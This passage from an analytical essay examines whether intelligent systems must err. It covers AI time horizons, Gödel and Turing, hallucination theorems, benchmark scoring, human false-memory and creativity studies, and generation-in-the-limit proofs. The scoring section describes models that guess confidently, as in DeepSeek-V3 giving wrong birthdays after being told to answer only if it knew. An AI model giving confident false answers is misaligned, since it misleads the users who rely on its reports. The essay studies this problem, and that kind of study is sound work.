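If capable models were becoming less coherent in the ordinary sense, they should struggle to finish long tasks. One commenter found the idea ridiculous because the industry measures its progress by how long an agent can stay on task. The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

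By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, but the growth since GPT-4 is far too large for either caveat to cancel out.

An agent can't finish a day's work unless most of its steps serve the same end, so models have become steadier in that sense. This doesn't contradict the findings on random error, because a time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds and error-incoherence describes its failures. Both can rise together. Imagine 100 tasks that each take an hour:

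| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always completes | 40 | 82 |
| Tasks it completes half the time | 20 | 16 |
| Tasks it never completes | 40 | 2 |
| Average success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Error-incoherence | 10% | 40% |

The newer model is better in every way that matters to a user, and its failures are more random because there are almost no tasks it can't do at all. The team made a similar distinction in its second reply, saying that developers work hard to reduce the number of errors but make no real effort to control whether the remaining errors are consistent or random.

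As agents improve, users will probably give them longer tasks, which may also change the failures people see. Hägele and colleagues found the most random errors in the longest attempts, but their SWE-bench runs lasted an hour at most, so it is uncertain whether the pattern continues in agents that work for a day.

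## Must an intelligent system make mistakes?

Averaging and voting can remove some of a system's errors, but Alan Turing thought that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He said this in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he had designed. If he was right, an intelligent machine that never errs is a contradiction in terms.

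### Gödel's theorem and the infallible machine

Turing was answering an argument based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. Suppose that such a system covers basic arithmetic and proves only true statements. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, usually called G, that is true if and only if the system can't prove it. It follows that the system misses a truth:

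1. If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood.
2. The system proves no falsehoods, so it doesn't prove G.
3. Since the system doesn't prove G, G is true.

A machine that prints only what the system proves will never print G, but a mathematician can follow these steps and see that G is true. In "Minds, Machines and Gödel", presented in 1959, the philosopher John Lucas concluded that no machine can fully represent a human mathematician. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He inferred that human consciousness does not follow any algorithm and looked to quantum mechanics for an explanation. Most scholars reject the argument.

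Years before Lucas and Penrose wrote, Turing replied that the theorem restricts only machines that never make mistakes. In a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he explained that if a machine must settle mathematical questions without ever giving a wrong result, it will leave some unanswered. A machine that may be wrong can answer all of them, including G. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, sometimes publishing false proofs and correcting them later.

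Human fallibility also weakens the other half of the argument, the claim that people can see the truth of G. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that the system never proves a falsehood. If the system is meant to describe her reasoning, she would have to know that she never makes a mathematical mistake, and she has plenty of evidence that she does. She can still prove that if the system is consistent, then G is true, but the system can prove that too. Turing (1950) wrote that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased when a machine does.

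Allowing a machine to make mistakes removes an obstacle to intelligence but doesn't make the machine intelligent. As Turing noted in the radio talk, a machine that produces every possible statement will eventually produce every true one. His 1947 remark also holds only if "infallible" means answering every question and never being wrong. Gödel's theorem allows for a machine that never asserts a falsehood but leaves some questions open. A mathematician can be intelligent without settling every question about numbers, so the theorem doesn't show that intelligence requires error.

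### Three measurements and two rules

Turing's 1950 paper mentions another source of error, unrelated to the limits of proof. A machine that works perfectly may still reach false conclusions if it learns by induction, generalising from cases it has observed to cases it hasn't.

Suppose that a seedling is 2 cm tall on day 1, 4 cm on day 2 and 6 cm on day 3. If *d* is the number of the day, both of these rules fit the measurements perfectly:

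height = 2*d*

height = 2*d* + (*d* − 1)(*d* − 2)(*d* − 3)

The extra term in the longer rule is zero on the first three days. On day 4 it is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the shorter rule predicts 8 cm and the longer one predicts 14 cm. Multiplying the extra term by a constant *k* changes the longer rule's prediction to 8 + 6*k*, so a rule that fits the first three days can predict any height on day 4, depending on *k*. Measuring the plant on day 4 would determine *k*, but the same problem would then arise for day 5.

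In his no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, David Wolpert showed that no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all possible worlds, with each world given equal weight. For example, after three dry days, the next two could be dry and dry, dry and wet, wet and dry, or wet and wet. A forecaster who predicts two dry days gets two, one, one and zero days right in these four worlds. A forecaster who predicts two wet days gets zero, one, one and two right. Both average one day out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

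Therefore, no learning method can guarantee correct predictions without assuming something about the world. But the theorems don't show that errors must be frequent in the actual world. They average equally over all possible worlds, most of which have no useful pattern for a brain or machine to learn. In ours, seedlings rarely more than double in height overnight, and one day's weather tends to resemble the next. A learner that prefers simple, smooth rules does well here, and it doesn't matter that it would do badly in worlds that don't exist. How often it errs depends on how well its assumptions fit its surroundings, which only observation can establish.

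### Facts that follow no rule

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A learner can work out a systematic fact from a rule, but even the best assumptions won't help it work out most arbitrary facts that are missing from its training text.

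Kalai and Vempala's result applies to models that are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated if it produces statements of a certain kind about as often as they occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala assume ideal training text, with no false statements.

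Suppose that a language model's training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and that 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. About 20% of the birthday mentions in fresh text should therefore be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model imitates the proportions of real text, so roughly 20% of its birthday statements will also be new. It has no information about which of these dates are right, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

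The theorem puts a lower limit on the rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The possible false statements about people's lunches vastly outnumber the true ones, so the term with 300 is close to zero. With birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term is 300/364 = 0.82, and the limit is empty unless more than 82% of the facts appear once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a tighter version for a simplified setting. With a calibrated model and 100 million training examples, their limit for the birthdays is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%. They also proved that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20%.

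The earlier paper's title overstates its theorem. Kalai and Vempala themselves say that hallucination is not inevitable, and that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause false statements about facts that are systematic or appear repeatedly. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined some lawyers $5,000 for relying on cases a model had made up. Such errors must have another cause, perhaps that a model lacks the capacity to store every title.

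*Innovation* (2026), which builds on this work, points out that the theory has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could occur in the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This makes little difference for guesses about what a stranger ate for lunch, which are almost certainly false, but the definition would also count a new discovery as a hallucination.

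### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. If *E* is the number of possible errors, a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The theorem is

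error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong verdicts) − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

For example, a single unknown birthday has one valid date and 364 errors, and a model that knows nothing gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the verdict on every date is "error". The valid date makes up half the test, so half the verdicts are wrong. Here δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it produces a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

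Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise will therefore lead a calibrated model to produce false ones. Sometimes the cause is a poor model. Older programs predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a program can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only "out of" in both cases. If both beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Better models can correct mistakes like these, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that isn't in the training text.

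A model that never errs must be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Pretraining discourages poor calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low can improve its predictions by rescaling them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. To show that it is not inevitable for every model, they describe a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know".

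### Grades that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame how the field grades models. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it, as in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

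One proposal is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* for answering. "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
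|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the expected score is 0.6 points, so it should guess.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison between real models. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the paper, two models are compared on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, gets 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstains on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 gets 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstains on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two percentage points. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the GPT-5 model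 scores −4.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, tested a simple way to reduce false answers in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced right ones, because a model sometimes discarded a right first answer when its second was wrong. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the method. The method also can't catch a mistake that a model repeats in both answers.

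Simple arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. It is harder to establish that such grading is the main reason models still hallucinate, since that depends on how companies train and choose their models. Companies seem to have some freedom in how they train and choose them, because they report results on many of the same tests and yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess.

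### What a machine can avoid

The proofs and examples support the claim that some error is unavoidable if a system has to answer questions its evidence doesn't settle. They don't show that false assertions are unavoidable, because a system can say "I don't know", although it would then answer fewer questions, perhaps far fewer. A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 75% confident may still be wrong in up to a quarter of its answers. To rule out false statements altogether, it would have to answer only when it was justifiably certain. That is possible for arithmetic or formal proof, but it would exclude most weather forecasts.

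Abstaining is also less help to a system that has to act. A self-driving car that doesn't know whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a rock still has to brake, swerve or carry on, and any of these could be a mistake.

The proofs also do not imply that a machine's errors must be human-like. Most people asked for a stranger's birthday say they don't know it, whereas a base model tends to supply a date. The errors of game-playing programs likewise depend on how people train them, and some are unlike any that a human player would make.

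Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable come from the theory of computation. Ziwei Xu and colleagues published the best-known one in 2024, using a technique related to Gödel's. The proof takes a numbered list of all possible language models and a numbered list of questions, then defines the truth so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on. Every model therefore gets something wrong. The truth can be as contrived as the proof requires, and any answer that doesn't match it counts as a hallucination, even "I don't know". The proof doesn't show whether mistakes will be common on questions that people actually ask. Kalai and colleagues accept that no machine can exceed the limits of computation, for instance by decrypting a well-encrypted message on demand, but they count "I don't know" as a valid answer to such a request.

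### Do models that know more guess less?

To find out whether knowledge and honesty about ignorance go together, researchers have to measure them separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models' factual recall on difficult questions from several fields. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. A model that answers few questions correctly but declines to answer most of the others would therefore have low accuracy and a low hallucination rate.

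In the November 2025 tests, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of its test, reports results for much stronger models. It also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines published figures with shares calculated from them, and rounding may put the calculated shares off by a point or so.

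| Model and edition | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in the 2026 edition. It gave far fewer wrong answers than the leaders of 2025, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The improvement came from knowing more, since when Fable 5.1 didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than two-thirds of the time, about as often as Grok 4 had. If it had guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Carbon, it would have been wrong on about 4% of all questions.

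Carbon had the highest net score, 54 against 46 for Fable 5.1, despite answering fewer questions correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right. So a very cautious model can still answer many questions correctly, but neither Gemini model matched the accuracy of the top model.

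These are only the leaders on each measure, so they don't give the correlation across all models. But Jackson and colleagues found all four combinations of high or low knowledge with high or low reliability, which suggests that neither determines the other. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and models from xAI, OpenAI and Google led on accuracy. A year later, Anthropic had the most accurate model and Google had the most cautious one. How often a model guesses therefore looks more like something developers can adjust than a fixed consequence of capability.

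Admitting ignorance doesn't take much capability either. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis ranking, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. OpenAI suggests that admitting ignorance can be easier for a less capable model. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, but a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

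## In people, do imagination, error and intelligence come apart?

The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach wrote in *Knowledge and Error* (1905) that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources", and that we can tell them apart only by whether they succeed. The psychologist James Reason took up the idea in *Human Error* (1990), arguing that the mental shortcuts that make people competent also cause their systematic mistakes. This is a claim about mechanism, but psychologists have mostly tested it by correlating people's scores for creativity, accuracy and intelligence.

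Reason discusses a person who meant to get the car out but, while passing through the back porch on the way to the garage, stopped to put on boots and a gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. The habit was useful because it normally took no thought. It caused a mistake only because the person's attention had wandered at the point where the routines for getting the car out and for gardening diverged. A moment's attention would have prevented the slip and left the habit intact.

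### Memory as reconstruction

The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis similarly argue that people remember an event by reassembling it from stored details. On their account, the same process can combine details from several events into one that hasn't happened, which helps people imagine and plan for the future. Someone might picture next summer's party in a friend's garden, with the band from a cousin's wedding. But a detail can also end up in the wrong memory, so this person might later "remember" the band playing in the garden. In *The seven sins of memory*, Schacter (2022) sorts memory errors into seven kinds, including absent-mindedness, and argues that each reflects something useful about how memory works.

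Some of the evidence comes from experiments that changed how people used their memories. *Linking creativity and false memory* (Thakral, Devitt and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of these. Brief training in recalling a past event in detail helped people think of more uses for everyday objects. In another experiment, the same training also made people recall more words they had never seen. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, people imagined future events in less detail and thought of fewer uses for objects.

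Such experiments are better evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation is, but the training effect may not be robust. *Evaluating the effects of episodic and semantic memory induction procedures* (2023) reports three experiments that found no clear evidence that such training specifically helps people produce ideas.

### Words that were never on the list

Thakral and colleagues then looked for a direct link between false memory and creativity. They ran two experiments online, each with 52 people in the final analysis:

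1. Participants studied eight lists of 12 related words. A list might contain "honey", "sugar" and "candy" but leave out "sweet", the word that connects them.
2. After a minute's distraction, they looked at 32 words and picked those they remembered from the lists. In the second experiment, they first typed every word they could recall.
3. They spent eight minutes listing uses for a brick, a test of divergent thinking. Raters scored the quantity of ideas (their number, variety and detail) separately from their originality.
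4. They tried to solve 24 word puzzles, a test of convergent thinking. For example, "figure" goes with "eight", "skate" and "stick".

People said they had seen just over half of the missing words, compared with about 60% of the words on the lists and under 10% of unrelated words. The table shows how strongly these false memories correlated with each kind of creative performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

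| Creative performance | False recognition, first experiment | False recognition, second experiment | False recall, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of ideas | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Originality of ideas | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Word puzzles solved | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Only the three correlations of 0.49 or more remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and even these are imprecise. With 52 people, a measured correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.67.

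False memory was therefore associated with having many ideas and, less consistently, with solving puzzles, but not reliably with having original ideas. This seriously limits the finding, because a creative product must be new as well as useful, and a person can have many ideas, such as twenty uses for a brick, without any of them being original.

Some people may tick more words and type more answers than others, but this probably doesn't fully explain the link between false recognition and quantity. Such a tendency would produce a correlation without any shared memory process, and people who recognised more of the missing words did also recognise more of the real ones. However, if we use the published correlations to hold true recognition constant, the link falls only to about 0.41 in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second.

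### How far the link extends

Thakral and colleagues report finding the link again in a further experiment with 52 people. Harvard Magazine's *Can Memory Be Related to Creative Cognition?* (2025) presents the finding as a general statement that people who excel at divergent thinking are more prone to memory distortions.

*Are Creative People More Susceptible to False Memory?*, a larger study of 196 younger and 138 older adults, gives reason to doubt such a general link. It used four memory tasks and asked people to think of uses for two objects. Having more ideas was linked to false memory only among younger adults, on one of the memory tasks and with one of the objects. Younger adults whose ideas were more original were less prone to false memory. In Thakral, Picado and colleagues' *Age-related differences in the relationship between creative thinking and false memory* (2026), a conference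 poster, false recognition was associated with divergent thinking only in younger adults, but false recall was associated with it in both age groups.

Being prone to false memories doesn't seem to be a single trait. Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, gave the same people three well-established tests and found that those who made errors on one were mostly not the ones who made errors on another. A correlation between creativity and the word-list error therefore doesn't show that creativity is correlated with memory errors in general.

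The effect of imagination also depends on the task. According to *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (2021), earlier researchers found that imagining events and actions increased false memories of them, but imagining the words on a list while studying them reduced false memories.

### When the false memory is the answer

Howe, Garner and colleagues (2010), in *A Brighter Side to Memory Illusions*, asked whether a false memory could help someone solve a problem. They tested 30 eleven-year-olds and 30 adults with an average age of 18. Each person heard four word lists, recalled as much of each as they could, and then tried eight puzzles like the one solved by "figure". The answers to four puzzles were the missing words from the lists that person had heard.

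| Before the puzzle | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the related list and falsely recalled the answer | 86% | 18.0 seconds |
| Heard the related list but didn't recall the answer | 67% | 24.7 seconds |
| Didn't hear the related list | 64% | 28.5 seconds |

This is a large effect. Differences between the three conditions accounted for about 34% of the variation in solution rates that other measured factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.344).

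However, the experiment didn't control who formed false memories. Someone with an unusually strong association between "tree" and "apple" might be more likely both to recall "tree" by mistake and to solve the puzzle, whether or not the false memory itself helped. The second experiment partly addresses this by leaving out the recall test and comparing all the puzzles whose lists people had heard with those whose lists they hadn't. Both children and adults still solved more of the puzzles whose lists they had heard, so hearing the lists helped.

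It is less clear that the mistake itself helped. Howe and colleagues think the list brings the missing word to mind, and that people falsely recall it when it comes to mind strongly enough. If so, thinking of "tree" is what helps with the puzzle, and someone who thought of it just as strongly but knew it hadn't been on the list should do equally well. The error and the insight would then share a cause, but neither would depend on the other. The experiment was also designed so that the word people falsely remembered was the right answer. If the list had brought a wrong answer to mind, it would probably have slowed people down.

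### Intelligence and creativity

Researchers have far more data on whether intelligent people are also creative. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found an average of 0.25. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also do better at divergent thinking about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

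The correlation between intelligence and creativity rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when researchers used test-like conditions, told people to be creative and scored originality. The two are therefore far from identical in people, but intelligence is, if anything, more closely linked to original ideas than to ideas in general. In Thakral and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, false memory was linked more closely to the number of ideas than to their originality.

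These tests measure creative potential, such as thinking of uses for a brick, rather than creative achievement, such as writing a novel. According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence matters for creativity only up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of 120. Jauk, Benedek and colleagues (2013) looked for such a level among 297 people without fixing it in advance. For the number of ideas, they found a threshold at an IQ of about 85. For originality, it was about 100 by a lenient standard and 120 by a strict one. They found no threshold for creative achievement, which rose with intelligence even among very intelligent people. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) later searched two other samples with several statistical methods and found no convincing evidence of a threshold. The hypothesis now looks doubtful, and where a threshold appears seems to depend on how researchers score creativity.

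### Biases that intelligence doesn't remove

The link between intelligence and rationality depends on the kind of rationality. In the 1990s, Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared American students' reasoning with their scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam that correlates strongly with intelligence tests. SAT scores correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with performance on several reasoning problems, including the card puzzle about vowels and even numbers and arguments whose conclusions are believable but don't follow.

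In *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability* (2008), Stanovich and West found that many other biases had almost no relationship with ability. More able students were about as susceptible to anchoring, to the framing of a choice and to the pull of money already spent. They were also no better at avoiding myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports one's own side. (University students differ less in ability than the general public, which tends to weaken correlations, but this can't explain why the same kind of students showed a clear relationship on some problems and almost none on others.)

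Stanovich and West explain the difference by what it takes to avoid each bias. A person must know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and be able to hold back the tempting answer while working out a better one. Intelligence helps most with the last of these. An exam question makes it clear that there is something to work out, but an anchoring experiment doesn't. In a typical framing experiment, each participant sees only one version of the choice, so even a highly intelligent participant has no inconsistency to notice.

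People are also poor judges of their own biases. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several well-known biases to people and asked how prone they and others were to each. Most people rated others as more biased than themselves. If anything, this blind spot was slightly larger in people with higher cognitive ability, and people without it were no better at avoiding the biases. Intelligence and rationality can therefore be only weakly correlated in people, at least for biases that nothing in the situation brings to their attention.

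### Linda and the wording of the question

Gerd Gigerenzer replies that many of these apparent biases are sensible habits that look foolish only in artificial tests. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students which city had more inhabitants, San Diego or San Antonio. About 62% of the American students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students. Most of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they could follow the simple rule of choosing the city they recognised. The rule works because large cities get mentioned more often. It can still give the wrong answer, since San Antonio had become the larger city by the 2010 census.

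The puzzle about Linda, the outspoken bank teller, became the best-known test of this reply. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rate the probability of statements about her, 82% rated "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller". Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that people don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense, and might well understand it as "plausible". When the two researchers asked about frequencies instead, only 13% made the mistake. If 100 people fit Linda's description and 20 of them are bank tellers, people can more easily see that no more than 20 can be feminist bank tellers.

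This is a strong reply about the Linda problem, but it doesn't extend to every bias. The bias blind spot, for example, doesn't depend on an ambiguous word. The frequency result also fits Stanovich and West's account, in which people often know a rule but don't notice that it applies until the wording gives them a hint.

### Does the conjunction fallacy help creativity?

Sobetska (2025), in *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, goes further than Gigerenzer and proposes that judgements like the one about Linda may reveal a kind of thinking that makes people creative, which AI developers could learn from. Her model, a diagram, presents creativity as a balance between chaotic and focused thinking, directed at a goal. It draws on brain research that associates spontaneous thought with one network, evaluating ideas with a second, and switching between the two with a third. Sobetska suggests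 hypotheses for later work but tested neither people nor AI systems, so there is no evidence yet that people who commit the fallacy are more creative.

Sobetska relies on Hertwig and Gigerenzer to show that people are answering a reasonable question about plausibility. But if they are, their answers aren't irrational, and the puzzle can't show that irrationality helps creativity. Sobetska also objects that classical probability theory applies only to events that can repeat indefinitely, and recommends Bayesian methods, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief. But a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts under Bayesian methods either.

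Other work points in the opposite direction. *Scientific Creativity* (2021) analyses discovery as the combination of ideas. It calls thinkers irrational if they keep returning to a combination already known to be useless or suppress one already known to be useful, and neither habit would help a scientist. By this definition, creative people can try strange ideas of unknown value without being irrational. *Free Your Mind* (2022) proposes that creative thinking helps people overcome some biases, but it is a narrative review based on indirect evidence.

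### What differences between people can show

A correlation between two abilities across people, or the lack of one, can mislead us about whether they share a mechanism. Two abilities may rise together without sharing any process, for instance because good schooling improves both. They may also depend on the same process without correlating, if that process works about equally well in everyone. Pupils need a working heart to pass an exam, for example, but in a healthy class the strength of their hearts would barely predict their results.

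Experiments like Howe and colleagues' avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose who hears which list. But all the participants rely on human memory, which doesn't keep an exact copy of the list. A computer program can keep the list in a file while another part of the program produces associations. It could then come up with "sweet" and still correctly report that the word wasn't on the list. So even if people can't recombine their memories without sometimes confusing them, the confusion could result from how human brains store the past and not be necessary for imagination.

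The human correlations with intelligence are no easier to apply to AI. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026) calls the human link between creativity and intelligence modest, and warns that its own comparison between brain networks and the workings of a language model is only a loose analogy. People share a brain design and a broadly similar childhood, so differences in their scores reflect fairly small variations on one design. AI systems can differ in architecture, training data and goals at once, and a developer can change one of these without changing the others. Researchers therefore have to test AI systems directly to find out whether creativity and error go together in them.

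## Is error the price of creativity in generative models?

A generative model that only repeated its training data would add no errors of its own, but it would create nothing new. To do that, it has to go beyond its examples, which rarely determine exactly what else would be right. Several researchers have formalized this problem, and their theorems are the most rigorous argument for a trade-off between novelty and accuracy.

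### Learning from examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an opponent and a learning program. By a language they mean any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. The rules are:

1. Both players have a numbered list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The opponent secretly chooses one.
2. The opponent shows the program one string from that language at a time, in any order, but must show every string sooner or later.
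3. After each example, the program produces a string that the opponent hasn't shown. Nobody tells the program whether its string is valid, meaning that it belongs to the chosen language.
4. The program wins if, from some point on, all its strings are valid.

In the 1960s Mark Gold studied a harder game, in which the program must name the language. He proved that no program can do this in general, even for quite simple kinds of language, and Dana Angluin later worked out which lists of candidate languages make it possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every list, a program can keep producing new valid strings forever while making only a finite number of mistakes.

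Their program achieves this but loses range. It keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and takes its strings from further and further down the chain. Once the chain includes the right language, every candidate below it contains only valid strings, because each is a subset of that language. But the program cannot determine when it has gone far enough, so it keeps going down. Early on, its candidates are too broad and it produces invalid strings, much as a chatbot hallucinates. Later, its output may shrink to a vanishingly small part of the language, a failure that machine-learning researchers call "mode collapse".

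### Two nested sets, and then infinitely many

Suppose the list has only two candidates, the set of all strings of letters and the set of strings with an even number of letters. The opponent has shown "ab", "code" and "models". No policy can yet guarantee that the program produces only valid strings and leaves none out. Producing "cat" is a mistake if only even lengths are valid, but ruling out odd-length strings like "cat" misses a huge number of valid strings if all lengths are valid.

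With two candidates, the dilemma is temporary, because the program can generate only strings of even length until the opponent shows one of odd length, which must happen eventually if odd lengths are valid. An infinite list of candidates can make the dilemma permanent. For example, the candidates could be the integers from 0 up, those from −1 up, those from −2 up and so on, together with the set of all integers. A program that always names a number larger than any it has seen will never be wrong, but it will also never name one smaller than those it has seen.

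Could a cleverer program eventually settle on exactly the valid numbers? The opponent can prevent it, by a method adapted from one that Kleinberg and Mullainathan use to explain Gold's result:

1. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on. The chosen set might be the numbers from 0 up, so the program must at some point rule out −1.
2. When it does, the opponent shows −1 and then carries on upwards from where it stopped. The program must now at some point rule out −2.
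3. The opponent then shows −2, and continues in this way forever.

Every whole number eventually appears, so all of them were valid from the start, yet the program never stops ruling out valid numbers. If it had not ruled out −1 in the first step, the opponent could have continued upwards forever, and −1 would have remained in the program's range as a permanent error.

### The impossibility theorem and its assumptions

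Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general result of this kind for examples drawn at random. They require that, as a generator's training set grows, the probability that it can produce anything invalid falls to zero and the probability that it can produce every valid string outside its training set rises to one. They call the second property breadth. If no program can identify the languages on a list in Gold's game, no generator in a very large class can meet both requirements. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, including language models connected to other software.

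The proof works by contradiction. A generator that met both requirements could produce every string in the language and no others. A program could then test whether the generator can produce one string after another, and use the results to identify the language from the list of candidates, which Gold and Angluin had already proved impossible.

How far the theorem applies to real models depends on three assumptions. The first is that the generator receives only valid examples. If it also receives strings marked as invalid, it can meet both requirements for every numbered list. In the game with whole numbers, for instance, marking −1 as invalid would settle the answer. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as support for training models on human feedback. But their proof assumes unlimited feedback that is always correct, whereas human raters make mistakes and can judge only a limited number of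 examples.

The second assumption is that the list is hard enough that identification fails. Most interesting infinite lists meet this assumption, but the pair of sets with "cat" does not.

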